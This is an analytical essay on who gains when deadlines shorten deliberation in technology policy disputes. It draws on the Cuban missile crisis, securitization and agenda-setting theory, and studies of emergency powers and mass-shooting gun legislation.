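# How shorter deliberation windows change the outcomes of technology policy crises

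## What a deliberation window is, and three claims about who gains when it shortens

Governments usually set rules for a technology slowly. A ministry or regulator publishes a proposal, companies and campaigners file objections, and legislators hold hearings and amend the text. This process can take years, but sometimes a court ruling, an attack or an ultimatum leaves officials only a few days. In 2014, Britain's Parliament passed a surveillance law in four days. When the deliberation window, the time for hearing evidence and objections, shrinks this much, someone usually gains, but people disagree about who. Some expect it to be the executive, meaning the president or prime minister, the ministers and the agencies under them. Others expect it to be incumbents, the firms or agencies that existing rules or markets already favor. Still others expect it to be safety advocates, the campaigners,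 researchers, regulators and occasionally developers who press for limits on a technology to prevent harm.

The deliberation window is the time between the event or demand that starts a dispute and the first binding decision, such as when a statute takes effect, a regulator serves an order, or a president signs a proclamation. A leaked draft or a ministerial speech does not close the window, and a later lawsuit does not reopen it. A court that hears the case once the measure is in force is reviewing it after the fact, and the people who win there may already have lived under the measure for a year or more.

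"Crisis" needs a narrower meaning here than it has in newspapers. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the political scientist Charles Hermann complained that analysts used the word for any urgent or important problem. He proposed defining a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Perception matters as much as fact, since officials act on the situation as they see it. Hermann treated threat, time and surprise as scales, so every situation can be placed inside a cube whose eight corners are the extreme combinations of the three.

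Hermann called a situation with high threat and short time but no surprise a reflexive situation. Officials saw the trouble coming and wrote a plan, so when it arrives they carry out the plan with small changes, faster than they would act in a crisis and with no chance to consider major alternatives. His example is the Berlin blockade of 1948. General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift to Washington by early April, and when the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to begin the next day. Many technology disputes, such as those over a law with an expiry date, look more like this than like a true crisis. Hermann later dropped surprise as a necessary condition, so most of these disputes would count as crises under his revised definition, but the distinction still matters because a foreseeable deadline gives somebody time to prepare a draft.

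### Who or what sets the clock

An event clock depends on physical or technical facts, such as a virus spreading, an attacker exploiting a software flaw, or a missile battery nearing completion. Nobody can extend it by negotiating, though experts can misjudge how much time is left. A legal clock runs to a date in a statute, contract or court order. Legislators or judges can usually move the date by a vote or ruling, so the deadline is firmer when an extension is harder to get. A party clock is a deadline that one side of a dispute announces to the other. That side can withdraw it at any time, and its force depends on what the other side believes will happen if the deadline passes.

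In practice the three kinds of deadline are hard to tell apart, and the parties have reasons to confuse them. An official who wants a vote by Friday has a stronger case if he cites an emergency than if he cites his own preference. Asking what would happen the day after the deadline if nobody acted, and who would cause it, helps to distinguish them. If the only consequence would be the minister's displeasure, the deadline is the minister's choice.

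### Kennedy's week in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of a decision that changed as the days passed, because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. On the morning of Tuesday 16 October 1962, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Before noon Kennedy had gathered the advisers historians call the ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. In the JFK Library's transcript, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argues that any air strike must come before the missiles become operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before the Soviets launched some. He also doubted the secret would keep for more than a week. By the end of the discussion, Kennedy was speaking as if he had settled on a strike ("we're going to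 take out these, uh, missiles") and had left open only whether to bomb the airfields too, or invade.

Over the next few days, debate moved the group toward a naval blockade. Under Secretary of State George Ball compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that a blockade would lead to negotiations, and McNamara came to favor one as pressure that Washington could increase later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still unanimously favored an attack. On 20 October, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade, and he ordered the military to have a strike on the missile sites ready within three days in case the blockade failed. He announced the blockade on television on 22 October and signed the proclamation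 on the 23rd. The window lasted seven days, counting to the signature.

The central military assessment changed little in that time. On 16 October one adviser, probably General Maxwell Taylor, had already told the president that a strike would never be completely effective. On 21 October McNamara and Taylor told him much the same, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*. The intervening days mostly gave Kennedy and his advisers time to argue about Berlin, where Kennedy expected the Soviets to retaliate, about how likely bombing was to end in invasion, and about whether the United States should attack a small country without warning.

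Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, thought the time available to deliberate was decisive. He wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) that a choice made in twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". He expressed a similar view in his private notes. Graham Allison reports in *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen an air strike, followed by an invasion, if forced to decide within the first 48 hours.

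Robert Kennedy's memoir is unreliable about his own role. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, checked it against the transcripts and found that he favored an invasion on the first day, came round to the blockade under Ball's influence, and was arguing for strikes again by 25 October. History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove...* describes him as a leading hawk throughout. His claim about speed holds up better, because on the tapes from 16 October the president sounds ready to order bombing. But the tapes also narrow that claim. If the president and many of his advisers were leaning toward a blockade by 18 October, as the History News Network piece says, the dangerous period was the first day or two, and three days might have been as good as seven. The ExComm also did not have to invent the blockade option. Declassified planning documents show that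 the navy began moving ships into position for a possible blockade on 3 October, almost two weeks before the president saw the photographs.

Sherwin (2020), in *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, is sure that the slower choice was also the better one. He concludes that an invasion would have led to nuclear war, because the invading force would have met four times as many Soviet troops as the CIA estimated, armed with tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had missed. That conclusion can't be tested, and earlier in the same essay he allows that the Soviets might not have answered an attack with force. He also credits luck for the peaceful ending, as do many of the recent histories surveyed in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, which treat the episode as a near-catastrophe as much as a success. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban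 Missile Crisis*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the committee never deliberated well, that it misread Soviet motives as a plot against West Berlin, and that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for wanting a peaceful settlement.

Waiting also had a disadvantage. By 20 October sixteen missiles were operational, so McNamara's deadline had passed before Kennedy acted, and he agreed that the threat grew worse each day.

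Robert Kennedy praised privacy and time together. He thought a decision that was both public and rushed would have been worse, which leaves open what a week of public argument would have done. Vice President Lyndon Johnson had told the first meeting that he was against consulting Congress or the allies much, and the extra days went to a small group the president had picked. This bears directly on technology disputes, where a longer window lets more people take part only if someone includes them.

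### Three claims about who gains

One claim is that the executive gains because it can act alone. A minister can sign an order the same day, while a legislature has to schedule, debate and vote, and a court has to wait for somebody to sue. Hermann expected that in a crisis the highest officials would take over the decision, and that the shortage of time, together with their authority to commit the government, would let them skip the usual procedures. If the claim is right, officials should gain powers during short windows that they had previously sought and failed to get, and should keep those powers after the emergency ends. The claim would be weakened if legislators or judges blocked or narrowed the measure before it took effect, or if the executive gained just as much when everyone had a year to argue. Studies of emergency powers provide the most direct evidence.

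Incumbents are supposed to gain from a shorter window because they are prepared. An official who must choose a text within days will take one that already exists, and established firms and agencies have drafts, lawyers and access to the minister. Hermann's work gives this some indirect support, though he was writing about foreign policy, not companies. He thought that when the threat is high and time is short, officials who expected the trouble carry out their prepared plan nearly unchanged. When the threat is high and time is long, people whose shelved ideas never won support get a hearing. Britain's notice in February 1947 that it could no longer pay to support Greece was a surprise of this second kind, and the weeks of work that followed led to the Marshall Plan. Evidence for the claim would be a final text that closely follows an incumbent's earlier draft, or one that costs its rivals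 more than it costs the incumbent. But a short window may also hurt incumbents, because they are best at slow politics, where they can pay for years of hearings and propose many amendments. Evidence against the claim would be a measure that officials push through over an established firm's objections, or one that a newcomer drafted.

If safety advocates gain from a shorter window, they gain through alarm. Their opponents can answer a predicted harm for years by citing cost and uncertainty, but after a visible harm that answer sounds callous, and a stalled proposal can pass. Scholars have studied this process as securitization (presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures) and through policy windows, the short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The claim would be supported if legislators or regulators adopted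 a limit on a technology during the alarm that they had refused before it, and still enforced it after the alarm faded. It would be weakened if the limit lapsed when attention moved on, or if officials used the alarm for something else, such as wider surveillance. The Cuban missile crisis is a reason for caution, because fresh alarm on 16 October 1962 pushed Kennedy's advisers toward bombing, and those who wanted restraint needed the extra days.

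### Judging an outcome

The fairest way to judge whether a party gained is to compare its position just before the trigger with its position when the window closes, looking at its legal authority, its standing against competitors and the limits on the technology. The comparison has to be repeated after review, once a court has ruled, an inquiry has reported or a sunset clause (a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it) has come due. The two results can differ a lot. A government may gain in the window and lose in court two years later, but what it gained in the meantime still matters.

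Neither reading proves that speed produced the result. A party that sets the deadline will pick a moment that suits it, so its gain may come from that timing or from its power, and it might have won on any timetable. The best check is a case in which the same institutions decided the same question slowly, but few disputes provide one. The record of each case should therefore include who set the deadline as well as the length of the window. The record for October 1962 follows.

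| Fact | Cuban missile crisis |
|---|---|
| Trigger | News on 16 October of Soviet missile sites in Cuba |
| Clock-setter | An event, the completion of the missiles, with a leak expected within about a week |
| Days available | Seven, to the proclamation of 23 October |
| Objections heard before or after the act | Before, but almost entirely among officials whom the president had chosen |
| Who had gained when the window closed | The president, who kept the decision and the option of a strike; within the ExComm, the supporters of a blockade |
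| What survived later review | The missiles went, after a Soviet promise on 28 October; the memoir's version of events did not fare so well |

One actor can fit two categories. An intelligence agency is part of the executive, and it is also an incumbent if existing law already gives it access to people's data. An AI developer that asks for strict safety rules may be both a sincere safety advocate and a market leader whose smaller rivals would struggle to pay for compliance. It is easier to classify gains than actors. New authority to act counts toward the claim about the executive, a stronger position against rivals toward the claim about incumbents, and a working limit on the technology toward the claim about safety advocates. If one measure gives an actor two of these gains, it is worth watching which one the actor fights to keep when the measure comes up for review.

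## How a problem becomes urgent: securitization and agenda-setting

Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments mostly handle road deaths as ordinary policy and terrorism as an emergency. This comparison, from Critical Legal Thinking's introductory essay *Key Concept* (2025), suggests that the size of a harm doesn't determine how urgently officials respond. To explain what does, scholars of international security study how leaders persuade others that a threat justifies breaking the usual rules. Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask why officials attend to one problem and neglect another, and what officials do while a problem has their attention. Both lines of research matter for the three claims, because whoever makes a problem urgent often decides how long everyone else has to object.

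### Securitization, step by step

In the 1980s and 1990s, many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security from armies and borders to poverty, human rights and the environment. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the Copenhagen School, were uneasy about this. They thought that calling these problems security issues would bring in the state and its habit of emergency measures. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue. Most issues never concern governments. Some become political, and officials debate them and spend money on them under the normal rules. A few become securitized, and officials then handle them outside those rules.

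The process starts when a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a minister or a general, says that a threat will destroy something with a recognized claim to survive. This could be the state, but perhaps also an industry, a nation's identity or an ecosystem. If an audience accepts the speaker's argument, the speaker can take an exceptional measure that the audience would normally refuse, such as secret surveillance or the suspension of a right.

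Suppose an energy minister tells parliament that foreign hackers are about to get into the power grid, that nobody will be able to remove them afterwards, and that the government needs the power to seize any software company's code by the end of the month. The minister is the speaker, the grid is the thing under threat, parliament is the audience, and the seizure power is the exceptional measure. The story follows the plot that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought typical: an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The deadline comes from the point of no return. Once listeners believe that action will be useless after a certain date, the debate shifts from how serious the danger is to how much time is left.

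Securitization theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences perform actions as well as describe things. Saying "I promise", for example, is making a promise. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that an official who uses the word "security" is also performing an action, by claiming a special right to use whatever means will block the threat. Wæver warned that people in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it, and he preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics. His chapter is the clearest theoretical source for the claim that the executive gains from urgency.

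A speaker's attempt to present a problem as a threat can also fail. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the attempt a securitizing move, and call it a securitization only if the audience accepts it. To be accepted, the alarm needs just enough support for officials to be able to justify an emergency measure, even if the measure never takes effect. An audience can therefore reject the alarm, accept it without any measure following, or accept it and grant the emergency power. Counting every alarming speech as a gain for the executive would miss the first two outcomes.

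Wæver's main example of failure is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, when unrest broke out, a communist party would replace its leader, the new leader would call for order, and the party elite would rally. In the final crisis, nobody at the top was willing to call for order. Wæver concluded that invoking security is always risky, because a leader who does it stakes his general authority on winning one dispute. Governments that set a deadline take a similar risk, since everyone can see if it passes and nothing happens.

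### Who has to be convinced

Critics have focused on the audience because the theory depends on its consent but gives little help in identifying it. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in their review of the field, *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original theory and point out that there is no firm test for acceptance. One scholar proposed treating a change in policy as evidence of acceptance, but that makes the reasoning circular for anyone asking whether alarm caused the change.

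In their review, Balzacq and his co-authors cite Paul Roe's study of Britain's 2003 decision to invade Iraq. Roe found that Tony Blair never persuaded the public but did win the vote in Parliament. He separates moral support, which the public gives or withholds, from formal support, which comes from the people who can authorize the act. The review's term for those people is the enabling audience.

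Public opinion takes time to form, and campaigners and opposition parties take time to organize it, so a government acting within a few days may have to convince only the enabling audience. That audience may be its own majority in parliament, a handful of committee chairs or, as in October 1962, the president alone. If that is right, a short window favors the executive most where the enabling audience is small and already friendly, and much less where a hostile legislature or an independent court has to agree first.

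Balzacq (2005) objected that many security claims break what philosophers of language call the rule of sincerity, because the speakers don't believe what they are telling their listeners. Speakers can also announce a deadline they don't believe is real.

Existing research doesn't show how often alarms work. There are many studies, and *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from 15 major journals. But Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that researchers have mostly chosen cases in which the alarm succeeded.

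### Powers that arrive without a speech

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and other scholars sometimes called the Paris School object more fundamentally that much security policy involves no dramatic speech. Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts build and link databases, and in time they come to treat migration, drug trafficking and terrorism as one connected problem. Huysmans, in *What's in an act?* (2011), calls such practices "little security nothings". Tugba Basaran made a similar point about airport zones where officials hold travelers they have not admitted. States create these seemingly exceptional zones through ordinary laws.

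In a more recent case, Spain's government introduced a program called BOSCO in 2017 to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, asked to see the source code in 2018, and the government refused on grounds of national security. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to give access. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, use the case to warn about the national security exemption in the European Union's AI Act. They work for a civil-liberties organization, and some of their other examples are about what governments might do. Hungary, for example, had not invoked the exemption for its facial recognition cameras. But in the BOSCO case, officials kept a welfare program's code secret for seven years with no emergency and no deadline.

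Wæver replies that if every routine counts as securitization, scholars will end up mapping whole societies and lose track of who is responsible for a decision. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends him by separating what a speaker does in saying something from its effect on listeners. An official with the legal authority to declare an emergency changes people's rights and duties by declaring it, even if nobody is frightened. Persuading the public is a different act, and researchers need different methods to study it.

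Vuori's distinction suits the study of deliberation windows because legal changes, unlike most changes of mood, leave a dated record. But it does not answer the Paris School's point. An agency can gain as much power from ten years of small administrative steps as from one week of crisis, so comparing only short windows would overstate how much of its power came from crises. The small steps also matter during that week, because an agency that has spent years building a system enters the crisis with a list of the powers it still lacks.

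### Twenty-five American texts about AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied securitization theory to the United States. The researchers collected 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They searched government departments' websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and kept those that contradicted their expectations. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

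The government texts split between threat talk and risk talk. Threat talk describes an enemy, little time and a need for exceptional measures. Risk talk describes harms that might come from many directions, and it leads to precautions that ordinary regulators can run. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times, and "militarization" accounts for 10.67% of its codes against 3.34% for "regulation". In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" accounts for 1.60% and "regulation" for 20.32%. Two texts used neither kind of talk.

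Most of the scientists and technical groups described a danger to all of humanity. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this statement as threat talk. They classify the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk talk because those scientists wanted governments to manage the danger through regular institutions.

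The two researchers prefer talk of risk to talk of threats, which they think feeds rivalry between states and lets governments skip normal procedures. They observe that many AI rules can be adopted without raising alarm. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and tests, and similar reporting is routine for drug makers and aircraft manufacturers. They think compulsory registration and control of every AI system above some capability level would probably require securitization first. If so, safety advocates need an emergency mainly for their most ambitious proposals.

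The study can't show that any of this talk worked, because it examines texts and not whether legislators or voters accepted the alarm. It also doesn't record how quickly anyone acted. The sample is small, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government texts that discussed security or risk, so the counts don't measure how common such language is in American debate. Some of the percentages are also less informative than they look. The document with the highest share of "militarization", at 43.7%, is a Congressional Research Service report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and a briefing on military uses of AI would score high even if its author wanted no emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the contrast between the Trump and Biden administrations inconclusive. The texts they discuss date from 2019 to 2024, so they don't cover the 2026 confrontations between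 Washington and the AI developer Anthropic.

### Three streams and an open window

McDonald (2008) argued in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the Copenhagen School looks only at the moment when a leader speaks. This approach leaves out the slow build-up beforehand and images such as the television pictures of the World Trade Center, and it can't explain why only some warnings persuade people. Research on agenda-setting fills part of this gap.

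John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government, mostly about health and transport. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials learn of problems through statistics, accidents and complaints, and attend to only some of them. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobbyists draft, criticize and revise proposals, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives someone the chance to join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who wait for this chance policy entrepreneurs. Many start with a solution and look for a problem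 to attach it to. Advocates of federal money for urban mass transit, for example, presented transit at different times as a solution to congestion, pollution and the energy shortage.

California's recent work on AI shows how ideas can enter the policy stream between windows. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed an AI safety bill, asked three academics to prepare a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published as a draft in March 2025 and finished in June, after a round of comments. It was written without a rush, and it recommended publishing more information about AI models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting accidents. That September, California enacted a transparency law for the largest developers.

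Kingdon's account of agenda-setting and the Copenhagen School's account of securitization are fairly compatible. Léonard and Kaunert suggest using Kingdon's streams to distinguish a securitizing speaker's audiences, since convincing specialists that a proposal would work differs from convincing legislators to vote for it.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined how focusing events can open the policy window. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at virtually the same time. Officials lose their usual head start, and groups that had been losing the argument can use the event to recruit support, while those who benefit from existing policy try to play it down. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 gave safety advocates such an opportunity. Congress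 had argued over oil-spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing on a law, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

Birkland also found that a disaster alone is not enough to change policy. After earthquakes, an organized community of engineers and scientists pressed for better building and planning. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress spent much more of its attention on relief. The event also does not determine the direction of the response. After mass shootings, for instance, Republican state legislatures in the United States have tended to loosen gun laws.

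The *Exxon Valdez* case took about seventeen months, which is short by the standards of Congress but very long compared with a four-day law. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that American policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in bursts. During the quiet periods, a small group of officials, legislators and firms runs the subject, protected by a favorable public image and by control over where decisions are made. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly. Challengers break it by changing the image and moving the dispute to another venue, such as a court, a state government or another committee. Attention then draws in more challengers, and change speeds up.

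Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress ran it with little opposition. Critics then shifted attention from cheap power to safety, and by 1977 Congress had broken up the commission and abolished the committee. The Three Mile Island accident came two years later. An observer who began with the accident would credit a focusing event with a defeat the industry had mostly suffered already.

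### Why a short window favors a ready-made proposal

A new proposal needs drafting, legal checks, and clearance by every department it affects. If this takes six weeks, even a good proposal can't compete in a ten-day window. A proposal written before the crisis has already been through most of these steps, and its supporters know the objections and have answers. An official facing a frightened public can also defend it more easily than something an aide wrote overnight.

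Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs use old proposals in long windows too, but a long window leaves time to change the text. Over several months, rivals can bring competing drafts, and legislators can cut provisions unrelated to the problem. When legislators have only several days, they mostly choose between one draft and nothing, and voting for nothing during an emergency is unpleasant. The law professor Roberta Romano has made a similar complaint about financial laws that follow crashes. The claim about windows of several days goes beyond Kingdon's evidence, because his windows usually lasted far longer.

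Much of the outcome depends on who was drafting before the crisis. An interior ministry may have a surveillance bill that parliament turned down last year, a trade association may have a liability exemption, and a campaign group may have a model law. Speed gives all of them an advantage over people who start thinking about the subject when the news breaks, and the advantage is greatest for those who can get their draft to the minister.

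### Attention hurts incumbents and access helps them

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that managers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands often got the takeover rules they wanted because few voters followed the subject. Legislators had little to gain from mastering it, so they deferred to managers' expertise, and journalists did much the same. Business representatives also sat on the working groups that wrote the rules. Managers had less control over executive pay, which makes voters angry. On this view, business power falls as public attention rises, so established firms should do badly in a crisis, which attracts a great deal of attention.

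A crisis also makes officials dependent on people who already know the subject. Mügge, in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), argues that this is especially true of AI, because the technology changes so fast that governments can't catch up with developers, and officials may not even know what expertise they lack. He says this uncertainty gives firms more scope to sell governments unnecessary systems or steer the rules, as long as the story about security sounds plausible. Mügge was writing while the EU's AI Act was still being negotiated, and his argument is about incentives. He doesn't measure how often firms succeeded. Haste would probably make the problem worse, because a ministry that has to decide in a weekend has no time to commission independent advice and will probably ask the firms instead.

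The two effects work in opposite directions, so in a hurried, highly public dispute an incumbent may lose one part of a measure and win another. The public follows the main question, such as whether the government will ban a product, but few people follow the definitions, thresholds, exemptions and starting dates. When the window is short, even legislators may not read them. Culpepper's quiet politics can therefore continue over these details during a public crisis. An incumbent that can't stop a measure may still shape it so that smaller rivals bear most of the cost.

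Technology companies with many loyal customers may not fit Culpepper's pattern. He and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that platforms such as Amazon gain allies among consumers because they are convenient, so public attention doesn't automatically hurt them. They thought a scandal could weaken this support by making people think as citizens instead of customers.

### What the theories predict

| Theory | Executive | Incumbents | Safety advocates |
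|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Gains, if the people who must approve the measure accept the alarm | Security agencies gain; firms gain if officials need their expertise | Gain only if an official with authority takes up their alarm, and may then lose control of the remedy |
| Kingdon's streams | Gains if it has a proposal on the shelf | Gain if they have a proposal and access | Gain if they have a draft and a sponsor in government |
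| Birkland's focusing events | No built-in advantage, since the public learns of the harm at the same time | Lose, unless they can play the event down | Gain if they were organized beforehand |
| Baumgartner and Jones's bursts | Depends on whether it belongs to the old monopoly | Lose when a burst breaks the monopoly, and are safe between bursts | Can win changes that last |
| Culpepper's quiet politics | No clear prediction | Lose on the headline and recover ground in the details | Gain while the public is watching |

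The account based on small audiences predicts that executives gain most where a few people can authorize the measure. It is wrong if executives gain just as much when an opposition legislature or a court has to approve the measure first. Kingdon's theory does not favor any of the three parties, so a measure that closely matched an agency's rejected bill would support both his theory and the first claim.

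Safety advocates should do worse when the window is very long or very short. Over several years, their opponents can wait for attention to fade, while a window of a few days leaves advocates no time to rally the public, so they depend on a minister or regulator who already agrees with them. Birkland's evidence suggests that they do best in between, with months of public attention and a proposal already written. A regulator that cares about the harm and has its own emergency powers could be an exception, because it can issue an order without having to persuade another official.

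## What studies of emergency powers and hurried laws have found

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that in an emergency the executive should decide and legislators and judges should defer. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which grew out of the counterterrorism debates after the September 2001 attacks, is the best-known modern defense of that view. Economists and political scientists have since gathered data that bear on it and on the claims about safety advocates and incumbents. Hardly any of the data concern technology, and most of the deliberation windows they cover lasted months.

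### The argument for deferring to the executive

Posner and Vermeule start from an observation: in emergencies, legislators and judges mostly let the executive do what it wants, whatever the constitution says. They then argue that legislators and judges are right to do so. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once a government has made the improvements that cost nothing, it can't get more security without giving up some liberty.
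2. An emergency makes security more valuable, so the best balance shifts toward it, and each day of delay costs more.
3. The executive can act fast and in secret, and it knows more about the threat than legislators or judges do.
4. Officials aren't more foolish or self-serving in an emergency than at other times, so the emergency adds no new reason to check them.
5. Legislators and judges should therefore defer, and return to their usual scrutiny when the emergency ends.

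The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argued against a simple trade-off in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), pointing out that emergency-room staff follow strict protocols because hurried people make mistakes. Requiring an official to show the evidence to someone outside the agency might similarly take an hour and prevent a blunder. Posner and Vermeule doubt that anyone can write good rules in advance, because emergencies differ so much.

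The claim that the executive knows more is most convincing for troop movements or a terrorist cell. In a dispute over software, the company that wrote it may know more than any ministry. The same reasoning would then favor deferring to the company, which is not the conclusion Posner and Vermeule want.

Critics also say that frightened officials overreact and target unpopular minorities. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges and legislators can panic too. That is fair, but it doesn't address cases where the executive controls the evidence. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court deferred to the army's judgment and upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2011 the Justice Department admitted that its lawyers had withheld an intelligence report from the Court that undercut the army's case.

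Emergencies do not reliably end. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. But Posner and Vermeule can point to many wartime powers that did lapse, so emergency powers do not always grow.

Posner and Vermeule's observation that courts and legislatures usually defer to the executive in emergencies has exceptions. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The steel companies had lawyers, money and a clear injury, and they went to court at once. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure. In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft that asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets and barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House voted down a much longer bill on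 29 September, and Congress passed one on 3 October with an oversight panel and a special inspector general. Posner and Vermeule can fairly reply that the Treasury still got the money and wide discretion over how to spend it, but legislators had attached conditions in under two weeks.

### Do stronger emergency powers work better?

If executives handle emergencies better when nobody can obstruct them, countries that give their executives more emergency power should lose fewer lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have spent years assembling data for testing such predictions. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), they count at least 137 countries that were under a state of emergency at some time between 1985 and 2014.

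One index of emergency powers has six parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Three parts measure how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who has to consent, and what grounds the constitution accepts. The other three measure the powers the executive gains, which may include dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, and seizing property or censoring the press.

They tested the index on natural disasters because no government can cause an earthquake in order to gain powers. The sample has up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and includes only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. The regression compares death tolls after adjusting for the number of people affected, the previous year's toll, and the country's income, population, region and form of government.

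Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and that the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths overall. In the worst disasters, governments with larger emergency powers also did more damage to physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use emergency provisions for purposes other than saving lives.

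The data may not fully support that conclusion. If the special powers themselves were causing deaths, the effect should be stronger where governments had declared an emergency, but declaring one made no measurable difference. Constitutions also rarely change, so the comparison is mostly between countries, and countries with generous emergency clauses may differ from others in ways the regression doesn't account for. The result is still evidence against Posner and Vermeule's third premise, since they would expect the extra powers to save lives and there is no sign that the powers did.

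Terrorism is closer to what Posner and Vermeule had in mind. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020, *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more attacks and less likely to do so in an election year, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under a state of emergency went on to suffer more attacks, but this is weak evidence on whether declaring an emergency prevents attacks, because a government facing a dangerous group is more likely both to declare one and to be attacked again.

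Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easier rules for declaring an emergency lead to more declarations after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

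A dispute with a technology company, or a new system that frightens officials, counts as a man-made event. If Peltz is right, the executive's gains in such cases should depend heavily on whether a court or an opposition can examine the order. This fits the prediction that executives gain most when only a few friendly people have to approve a measure. It is also a reason not to treat Posner and Vermeule's argument as advice for every government, since they made it about a country with strong courts and regular elections.

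### What alarm did to gun laws

The best statistical evidence on whether a visible harm helps people who want limits comes from American gun policy. Mass shootings account for about 0.13% of gun deaths in the United States, but they get enormous attention, and their timing is close to random. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin used that randomness to study how shootings affect legislation. They collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, and compared the change in a state's legislative activity after a mass shooting with the change in other states (a difference-in-differences design). They counted shootings that killed at least four people, three or more of them unrelated to the shooter, and that had no link to gangs or other crime.

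A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 more in an average state. Each death in a mass shooting seemed to affect the number of bills as much as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though that estimate is imprecise. States also tended to see more bills when shootings received more television coverage.

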